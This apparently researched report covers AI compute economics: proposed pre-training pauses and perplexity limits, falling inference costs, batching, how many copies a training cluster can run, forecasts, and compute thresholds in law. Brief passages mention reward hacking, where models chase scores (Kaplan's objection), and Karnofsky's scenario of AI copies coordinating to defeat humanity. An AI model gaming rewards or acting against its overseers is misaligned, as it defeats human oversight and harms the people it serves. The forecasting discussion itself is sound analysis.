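Developers may also choose to slow down. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen its safeguards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued. At fivefold growth a year, training compute increases by only about 20% in six weeks, so the delay barely affects the trend unless Anthropic extends it or other developers follow.

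Pachocki's November proposal could have a larger effect. Developers would agree on limits for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and is another way of expressing pre-training loss. They would not train models with perplexity below those limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki reported that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and he expected further major changes in ability at around 0.68 to 0.7.

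In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. The figures that IT之家 reproduces from Kaplan's reply show this problem. The last column is a score on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
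|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that developers could also use the time to find better training methods. Kaplan preferred to combine several measures, including capability tests once all training is finished, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

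In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought that a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other proposals, partly because developers could evade it. For example, a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look less capable than it is.

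Even a limit that everyone obeyed would not directly cap training compute. A developer at the limit could spend more on reinforcement learning, or overtrain a smaller model to the same loss. Pre-training a model to a given loss would also take less compute each year as algorithms improved. The limit would slow the growth of total training budgets only if developers found these other uses less valuable than the larger pre-training runs they gave up.

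## Will inference keep getting cheaper?

The cost of reaching a given level of ability will probably keep falling several-fold a year, and fastest for levels that models have only just reached. But the best models have recently become more expensive to use, and a chip shortage could keep their prices high.

### How fast the cost is falling

Epoch AI estimates that cost at fixed capability falls 13-fold a year (*The plunging price of thought*, Roodman, 2026; summarized in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye, 2026). It took five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and worked out the lowest cost of reaching particular scores at different dates over three years. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, so after a year it was about 8% (0.53⁴) of what it had been.

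The cost of reaching one score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell much faster than that. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered 75% of the questions correctly at about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye calculate a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year. They date o3 to January 31, 2025, but Epoch AI elsewhere gives its release date as April 16, which would make the annual rate even higher.

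The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it. It initially falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, and two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the decline slows steadily over that period, reaching the score becomes about 37 times cheaper in the first year and 9 times cheaper in the second. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Some of the early fall may therefore be in profit margins rather than compute.

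The rate also varies by subject, from 7–10-fold a year on games to 16–19-fold on mathematics. Even within mathematics, TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* adds that developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests without improving it as much for real work. The costs of failed attempts and of people checking the results, which are also part of real work, need not fall at the same rate.

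### Why other estimates differ

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. That analysis tracked the price per token, while the newer one tracks the cost of answering a question. The two measures can differ widely for reasoning models, which generate many more tokens. If a new model's price per token is a tenth of the old one's but it needs five times as many tokens, the cost of an answer only halves.

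The earlier estimate was also higher because the fastest price falls came in the last year of its data. Epoch AI doubted at the time that those falls would persist.

*The Price of Progress* found that the price of inference at fixed performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites Erol's finding of a 24.5-fold annual fall on one set of mathematics problems and only a 3.2-fold fall on another. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measured much slower declines, with prices taking 1.10 years to halve for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Du grouped models by price tier, and the models in each tier kept improving, so customers were getting better models as well as lower prices.

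| Estimate | What it tracks | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cost of reaching a benchmark score | 13-fold |
| Epoch AI, earlier | Price per token of models that reach a score | 9- to 900-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a model at fixed performance | 5- to 10-fold |
| Du, economy tier | List price per token | 1.9-fold |
| Du, mid-tier | List price per token | 1.6-fold |

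### How one rack of chips serves many users

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long it takes to read a prompt and write the answer with Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. The model runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, and each request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. The chips can do arithmetic and move data in and out of memory at the same time, so each stage takes as long as the slower of the two.

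Arithmetic limits the speed of the reading stage. The rack takes about 1 millisecond to do the arithmetic for each prompt. Its memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so fetching all 500 gigabytes of parameters takes about 0.9 milliseconds, and one fetch serves every prompt in the batch. A batch of 100 prompts therefore takes about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and only about 1 millisecond of data movement.

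Memory limits the writing stage, because the rack has to fetch the parameters again for every token. Fetching them takes 868 milliseconds over a 1,000-token answer, whether the rack is serving one user or a hundred. Each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds for fetching the stored results of their own conversation, and at most a similar amount of time for arithmetic.

Operators can use the idle arithmetic units during writing to start reading the next batch of prompts. The time to serve a batch of B users is then whichever of these is longer:

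- arithmetic for both stages: 1.5B milliseconds
- moving data for both stages: 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

The two are equal at about 870 users. Up to that point, the cost per token falls with each extra user because they all share the same fetch of the parameters. Beyond it, extra users make everyone wait longer without lowering the cost per token. The table shows the formula's results for different batch sizes.

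| Users in the batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user | Chip time per token, compared with a full batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 580 times |
| 10 | 11,400 | 1,140 | 58 times |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 | 6 times |
| 870 | 667,000 | 770 | the same |
| 1,740 | 667,000 | 380 | the same |

These speeds assume perfect hardware. The first two rows also exaggerate how inefficient small batches are, since a mixture-of-experts model doesn't need all its parameters when it serves only a few users. Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 test runs of a closely related model. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. After these corrections, the rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second.

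A newer Nvidia system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, shows the same trade-off between speed and cost. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports measurements from the benchmarking group MLCommons. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, or about 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced only 804 tokens a second, but each user got 161. If the system costs the same per hour either way, a token costs about 61 times as much with five requests. A company can therefore lower its price by making customers wait longer.

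Long prompts reduce the savings from batching. In Epoch AI's calculation, the most efficient batch is about 130 users with 25,000-token prompts, instead of 870, because the arithmetic for attention grows quickly with length. Agents often process long histories, so they benefit less from batching than short chats do.

### What makes inference cheaper

Chip performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year on average, but Epoch AI notes that it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as companies switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the cost of a fixed level of capability falls 13-fold a year, chips account for a factor of 1.49 and other causes account for the remaining factor of 8.7.

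That division understates what new chips do for inference, because 1.49 measures arithmetic and not memory. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim of up to 35 times lower cost per token than on its previous generation of chips. This is the best case, for users who want fast responses, and it includes software improvements.

Lower precision means storing each parameter in fewer bits. In Epoch AI's example, Kimi K2.6 uses 4 bits per parameter. At 8 bits, the rack would have to fetch twice as much data, and the 868 milliseconds would become about 1,740. Newer chips also do 4-bit arithmetic faster than 8-bit. But a developer who has already reached 4 bits can halve the number only twice more, to a single bit. The venture capital firm a16z also doubted that reductions in precision could keep lowering costs at the same rate.

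Better software gets more work out of the same chips. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves the main model a pass, so the chips fetch its parameters less often. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of writing but raises total output only by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up reading. Nvidia says updates to one of its software libraries raised performance on some fast-response workloads up to fivefold in four months.

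The remaining cause is that models do more with each parameter and token. Overtraining, distillation and reinforcement learning all contribute, and all take extra training compute. Developers can also find better data or training methods, which lower the cost of both training and inference.

| Cause | Does it take extra training compute? |
|---|---|
| Better chips | No |
| Lower precision | Little or none |
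| Serving software | Little, mainly for the draft model |
| Mixture-of-experts design | No, it also makes training cheaper |
| Better data and training methods | Not in the final run, but finding them takes experiments |
| Overtraining | Yes |
| Distillation | Yes, to train the teacher and generate its text |
| Reinforcement learning that shortens answers | Yes |

Only the last three causes directly link cheaper inference to larger training runs. Of these, overtraining cannot provide large savings every year, because each further cut in model size takes much more training compute than the last. Distillation could contribute for longer, because each larger model can become the teacher for a new set of small ones. If training budgets stopped growing, inference would still get cheaper, but developers would have no larger teachers to distill from, and nobody has measured how much of the 8.7-fold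 improvement would disappear.

### Why price is not compute

These cost estimates are based on prices, which include companies' margins. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half the price of its GPT models after paying to serve them, while Moonshot AI sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot AI does for Kimi K2.6. If the guess is right, GPT-5.5 costs only about 3.75 times as much to serve, and the rest of the price difference is margin.

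Competition can reduce margins quickly. When a developer releases an open model, other companies can host it and undercut one another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks. Companies can also charge less than their costs if investors cover the losses. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that the price decline might look much flatter if it included those losses.

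Prices can also fall more slowly than costs. Anthropic's revenue for each dollar it spent serving paying customers rose sixfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If the mix of work stayed constant, the factor by which its serving costs fell was six times the factor for its prices. An estimate of its technical progress based on its list prices would therefore have missed most of that progress.

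A chip shortage raises prices without changing the compute needed for a task. Anthropic paid extra for short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026. It had earlier cut customers' usage limits at busy times and rewarded them for using its models at quieter times. A lower limit makes a subscription more expensive per task even if the monthly fee stays the same.

### The supply of chips and the demand for tokens

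Epoch AI extended its calculation to all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. If they all ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, or 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Making the prompts 16 times longer reduces output by a factor of 40.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that this capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and prompt length. The total arithmetic speed of the world's chips was growing 3.4-fold a year and their total memory speed 4.1-fold, and in the long run the slower-growing of the two sets the limit. Demand appeared to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the number of tokens that Google and the industry as a whole were processing.

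The industry total was about 5 billion tokens a second, including prompts. The chips could handle that easily if the prompts were short. Coding agents could need much more. Epoch AI started from the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, about 47% of whom use AI every day. If all those daily users used as many tokens as Meta's employees, or as many as Apple allows some of its engineers, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

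With 25,000-token prompts, about the average for coding agents, the chips could supply between 1.5 and 30 times that demand. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of supply to demand falls by a factor of 2.9 each year, and the surplus would be gone in between five months and three years. With 128,000-token prompts, demand could already be eight times supply. These figures are very rough, because they cover fewer than half the world's chips and only one profession. The token counts also include an unknown number from models that are much smaller than Kimi K2.6 and use far less compute.

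Supply has since turned out to be growing faster than Epoch AI thought, at least for agents. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute. The agent figure is based on an index introduced in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index assumes that each request adds about 1,000 new tokens to a stored history of 262,000, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). For this work, a Blackwell Ultra GB300 chip has eight times the capacity of the older H200.

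That growth is likely to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the 4.6-fold growth of the total. Nvidia's next chip is only a 2.2-fold improvement on the GB300. The index also assumes good software, and in a test with Kimi K3 the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output.

Even 4.6-fold growth would not keep up with tenfold growth in demand. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reported in September that token use had risen more than 25-fold in a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of coding agent use by OpenAI researchers had recently been doubling about every month. In November, Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

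### Can the decline continue?

The shortage is unlikely to stop older abilities from getting cheaper. Demand is outgrowing supply by a factor of two to three a year, but better models and software have been cutting the price of a given level of ability by a factor of about nine a year, though falling margins may account for part of that. Customers satisfied with last year's quality can move to smaller models, which need fewer chips. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. Owners of such cards can run these models however scarce data-centre chips become, which limits what a company can charge for the same quality.

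The stronger argument for a slowdown is that several of the causes of the decline are approaching their limits. Parameters can't shrink far below 4 bits, batching saves nothing more once the arithmetic units are fully used, and the next generation of chips brings a smaller improvement than the last. A model also has to generate a minimum number of tokens to produce a long document or program. Chips continue to improve, so these limits don't set a fixed floor on cost, but they could bring the annual decline well below 13-fold.

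How much this matters depends on how far the rate drops. Consider a task that costs $1 today:

| Annual fall in cost | Cost after three years |
|---|---|
| 13-fold, the recent average | 0.05 cents |
| 4.7-fold, the rate for scores reached two years ago | 1 cent |
| 1.49-fold, the rate from better chips alone | 30 cents |

The middle row is a reasonable cautious forecast for abilities that models already have. It is the rate Epoch AI measured after the initial premium had mostly disappeared. The decline would be as slow as in the bottom row only if software and models both stopped improving.

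*The Price of Progress* found that running models at the leading level of performance costs more each year, even as any given level gets cheaper. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that OpenAI charged $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, compared with $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens to reach a similar score on a general index, but the savings didn't offset the higher price. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on the same index, up from $3.14 for its predecessor, even though Anthropic had cut one of its charges by 75%.

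Developers have good reasons to keep making their best models more expensive to run, because larger models and longer reasoning improve results and some customers will pay for them. Epoch AI expects a shortage to strengthen this pattern, as customers with the most productive uses, such as coding, bid up the price of the largest models and everyday users move to smaller ones.

Such high prices may not last long for any given level of ability. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on many tasks, and Xataka notes that Opus 5.5 costs less per token than the earlier Opus 5. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two new models, matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only about two months. The cost per task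 covers the tokens a model reads, the tokens it uses for reasoning, and its answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Sonnet 4.6*.

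## How many copies of a model can run on the compute that trained it?

The chips that trained a leading language model can usually run between ten thousand and a million copies of it. The number depends mainly on how much text the model trained on, how long training lasted and how efficiently the chips generate text. Forecasters care about it because it limits how much work a new model can do in its first weeks, before its developer gets more chips.

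### The copies formula

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP. If the run lasts S seconds, the cluster performs 6ND/S FLOP each second. Generating one token takes 2N FLOP, so the same chips could generate 3D/S tokens a second. If each copy generates v tokens a second, then:

number of copies = 3D / (S × v)

Lukas Finnveden derives the same result in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, a post on LessWrong. Model size cancels out because a larger model needs more compute for each copy but also took a larger cluster to train on the same text in the same time.

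If training takes 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and each copy processes 50 tokens a second, the compute that trained a model on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, could run about 2,000 copies of it. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3, it could run about 100,000 copies. For one trained on 170 trillion, Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026, it could run 1.2 million. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei likewise expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, based on the clusters projected for about 2027.

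If a developer takes twice as long to do the same training, it needs only half as many chips, and those chips can run only half as many copies.

### Correcting for efficiency and long reasoning

The formula assumes that chips work as efficiently when they generate text as when they train a model. If they reach 40% of peak speed in training and 4% in generation, the estimate falls from 100,000 copies to 10,000.

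The correction is smaller for Kimi K2. About 350 Blackwell chips, or five racks, could have pre-trained it in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. The formula gives 108,000 copies on those chips. Epoch AI estimates that a rack running the closely related Kimi K2.6 generates about 400,000 tokens a second, so the five racks could run just under 40,000 copies. The gap is less than threefold, partly because operators serve many users at once and store the parameters in 4 bits.

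Running each copy faster reduces the total further. Dean (2025, *Compute Forecast*) considers 1,000 specialised chips of a kind a leading developer might have in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts total output by a factor of about 15.

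Long reasoning matters more than either correction. The cluster can generate 3D tokens in the time the training run took. If each task takes n tokens, the cluster can complete 3D/n tasks in that time, which equals the per-task ratio. The table shows the number of tasks per day for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days.

| Tokens per task | Tasks per day at training efficiency | Tasks per day at a tenth of that |
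|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (short answer) | 450 million | 45 million |
| 1 million (agent task) | 450,000 | 45,000 |
| 27.2 million (average SWE-Marathon run) | 17,000 | 1,700 |
| 130 billion (OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run) | 3.5 | one every three days |

The agent rows are somewhat pessimistic, because many of an agent's tokens are old input that the system doesn't have to process again.

### Forecasts that use the ratio

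In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to transform the world. Nobody had such a model to measure, so Cotra started from the human brain. According to a report on brain computation from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need about ten times that, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the time in which the model does what a person does in one second.

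Cotra then derived training compute from the compute needed to run the model:

training compute = F × H × KP^α

F is the compute per subjective second. H is the effective horizon, roughly how many subjective seconds of activity make up one useful training example. The last term is the number of examples, which grows with the number of parameters, P. Cotra put P at around 3 × 10¹⁴ and thought H could be anything from one second to several years, so the median estimates of training compute ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

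Dividing training compute by F leaves only H × KP^α, so the ratio in this forecast depends only on assumptions about training data. Even the lowest median, 10³¹ FLOP, would run the model for 10¹⁵ subjective seconds, or about 30 million copies for a year.

Holden Karnofsky used Cotra's framework to argue that AI could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes 10³⁰ FLOP to train the first human-level system and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run it. The training compute could then run about 300 million copies for a year, or 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, and they could research how to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky argues that if they coordinated against humanity, their numbers and resources could be enough to win.

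The figure of 300 million depends heavily on how much compute each copy needs to run. Karnofsky describes 10¹⁴ as about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, but Cotra's central figure for a transformative model is 10¹⁶. Using that figure with the same training compute gives 3 million copies. Karnofsky anticipates this objection and says that Cotra's central assumptions would strengthen the argument, because they also involve much more training compute.

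The compute used to train a current model on 170 trillion tokens could run about 4 million copies of it for a year at four tokens a second, roughly the speed of human speech. If generation were a tenth as efficient as training and each useful token took 100 tokens of hidden reasoning, the number of copies would drop to about 4,000.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) explicitly includes the supply of copies in its forecast. It estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Automating a task requires a model that can do it and enough compute to run the copies that would replace everyone who does it now. Davidson's best guess was that training AI able to automate every task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to automate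 20%. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more operations. The simulation's median time between the two was about three years.

In Davidson's model, developers can also reach full automation sooner, with less training, by using enormous amounts of inference compute. Its median date for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's, though both used the same distribution of training requirements. Substituting inference compute for training accounts for only part of that difference, because Davidson also assumed higher spending and included the effect of AI speeding up its own development.

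### Increasing returns to compute

In *Train once, deploy many*, Epoch AI derives increasing returns to compute from two assumptions about output, f, as a function of training compute, T, and inference compute, I:

- Doubling inference compute doubles output, because a developer can run twice as many copies.
- One order of magnitude of training compute can replace c orders of magnitude of inference compute at the same output.

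The first assumption implies that output is proportional to inference compute when training compute is fixed. The second implies that T units of training compute and I units of inference compute produce as much as 1 unit of training compute and I × T^c units of inference compute. Output is therefore proportional to I × T^c.

Epoch AI gives an example with c equal to 1:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Inference compute (FLOP) | Output |
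|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 1 |
| B | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| C | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 2 |
| D | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 |

Going from A to D doubles total compute and quadruples output. In general, doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1+c), where c is the exchange rate. Researchers have measured exchange rates from about 0.3 to 2.7, which would multiply output by about 2.5 to 13.

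Training and inference compute can substitute for each other only over a few orders of magnitude, but returns still increase if developers scale up both and keep their ratio within that range. Returns stop increasing once more training no longer improves performance on the task. This must happen eventually, because producing a token takes at least about one FLOP.

Epoch AI also describes an imaginary economy in which AI makes computer chips and uses all of them for more training and inference. With c equal to 1, each doubling of the chip stock eventually doubles the stock's growth rate, so growth keeps accelerating. The model leaves out every other input to production, as well as wear on the chips, so it shows a tendency and can't be used to predict growth rates.

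The weakest assumption is that twice as many copies do twice as much. That is reasonable for answering customers' questions, but a research project whose steps depend on one another may gain little from more copies. Identical copies may also be less useful than specialised models. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, considering 1.2 million identical copies, objects that a model trained only on DNA sequences would predict DNA better than a model of the same size trained on both DNA and computer code.

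### Few copies at first

Karnofsky's scenario starts with a huge number of cheap workers. Ord expects fewer and more expensive ones if developers reach human-level ability by increasing inference compute. If each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks in the same time. The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Safety researchers could then study them, and governments could see them demonstrated, before they had much effect on the economy.

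Such a period might be short. According to Epoch AI's price data, the cost of reaching a new level of ability falls about 37-fold in the first year and 100-fold in about 16 months. Some of that fall comes from lower profit margins and better chips, so the number of copies that fit on the original cluster would grow more slowly than the cost falls.

Finnveden accepts that the supply of tokens will be enormous but expects each one to be worth little. When the post appeared, the world's AI chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Suppose a quarter of them trained a compute-optimal model for a year. The same chips could then generate about 23 million tokens a second at 50% efficiency. A larger training run would use more text and so allow more tokens, while a smaller one would leave more of the world's chips available relative to the model's size. Finnveden therefore treats 23 million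 tokens a second as a rough minimum for any model the world can afford to train.

That is far more than the number of human AI researchers. If one token were as useful as one second of a researcher's thought, AI would already be doing much more research than people. AI must therefore overtake human researchers before its tokens become that useful. It would do so by working for a long time, dividing problems among many copies, or generating many solutions and choosing the best. Finnveden thought this would make early systems easier to supervise, because people could follow the individual steps.

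A later review of the post pointed out that reasoning models had used extra inference to improve the quality of their thinking, and that leading models had sped up to around 100 tokens a second. Finnveden replied that a long chain of weak steps still fits the argument, but conceded that OpenAI may have trained o3 on the outcomes of long reasoning, which would undermine some of the hopes for easy supervision.

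These views differ in what they predict if the per-task ratio changes:

| View | If the ratio rises | If the ratio falls |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | A new model starts with a larger population of copies | The population starts small and grows only if copies earn more than they cost |
| Ord | New abilities are cheap from the start and spread quickly | New abilities are scarce and expensive at first |
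| Finnveden | Each token does more of the work, so people can follow less of the reasoning | Ability comes from many weak steps, which are easier to supervise |
| Epoch AI | Returns keep increasing while more training still saves inference | Returns keep increasing unless extra inference can no longer make up for missing training |

The ratio has fallen for the hardest tasks, which favours Ord and Finnveden's view when a new ability first appears. For any fixed task, the ratio rises again as later models need fewer tokens, which makes Karnofsky's large populations of copies more plausible.

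### The compute split in AI 2027

Dean's forecast is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It assumes that the leading developer divides its compute as follows:

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
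| Serving users | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls this section a best guess rather than an informed forecast. Even so, Dean's estimate of the share of compute that goes to serving users has been fairly accurate. OpenAI spent about 26% of its compute budget on serving users in 2024, and between a third and a half in 2025. Anthropic spent about 40% in 2025 and at most 34% in the first half of 2026.

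The split within R&D looks less accurate. Final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, compared with Dean's 40% for all training runs. Dean's category also includes runs for models that OpenAI didn't release, so the true gap is smaller. Even so, 4% for experiments was probably too low.

The forecast's largest changes come in 2027, when the developer shifts compute from customers to research and no longer starts large pre-training runs. Anthropic's accounts already show a similar shift in compute, with R&D and internal use rising from 51% to 66% of its compute spending in a year. But Anthropic plans to begin pre-training its next flagship model in January 2027.

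Dean expects the developer to use 6% of its compute to run 300,000 AI researchers in early 2027, each generating 230 tokens a second. The share stays at 6% because more copies would not help much when the existing ones already had more ideas than the developer had compute to test. If Dean is right, the number of copies will soon stop being the main limit on AI research, and the compute left for experiments will matter more.

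### Rules based on training compute

Some legal requirements apply only to models above a threshold of training compute. As of October 2025, the EU's AI Act imposed extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's new AI safety law used a threshold of 10²⁶. Such thresholds let regulators concentrate on a few models, as long as training compute is a good guide to what a model can do.

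Ord argues that inference scaling makes training compute a worse guide to a model's capability. An earlier version of the argument, published by Forethought, suggests that each additional order of magnitude of inference compute improves performance about as much as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times as much inference compute might then perform like one trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP.

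Making answers 10,000 times longer would take a lot of compute for millions of users but little for a few important tasks. Trinity Large took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Lengthening one of its answers from 1,000 tokens to 10 million would take about a five-millionth of that compute. Someone seeking help with a weapon needs only a few such answers, so the small number of copies offers little protection.

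In the earlier essay, Ord thought this might make compute thresholds unworkable, but by October thought it complicated them without being a reason to abandon them. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from more inference, so the most capable ones would probably still be above the threshold. Regulators could add a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, though this would make the rules more complex. They could also test what models can do with a lot of inference compute. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

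Ruiloba Portilla partly disagrees, arguing that thresholds remain useful because gains from inference level off and models with more training score higher at every token budget, though regulators may need to adjust the thresholds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, which proposed the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, also wants to monitor those above 10²² and ban post-training above 10²³.

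The measured exchange rate is close to Ord's. At 1.16 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training, replacing three orders of magnitude of training takes about 3,000 times as much inference, somewhat less than Ord's 10,000. But Villalobos and Atkinson expected extra inference to save only about one order of magnitude of training compute on most tasks, so Ord's example, which saves three, probably overstates the possible saving except where answers are easy to check.

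Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about Ord's other argument, that developers could repeatedly train new models on the results of inference. Public data can't show whether they are doing this successfully, but the conditions for it are improving. Models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the compute-optimal size, and the median cost of running one broad set of benchmarks at a given score has fallen 73-fold a year. According to Ord, the EU's threshold counts inference used in training, but the Act requires oversight only when a developer puts a model on the EU market. A company could therefore repeat the process several times before regulators knew how capable its models had become.
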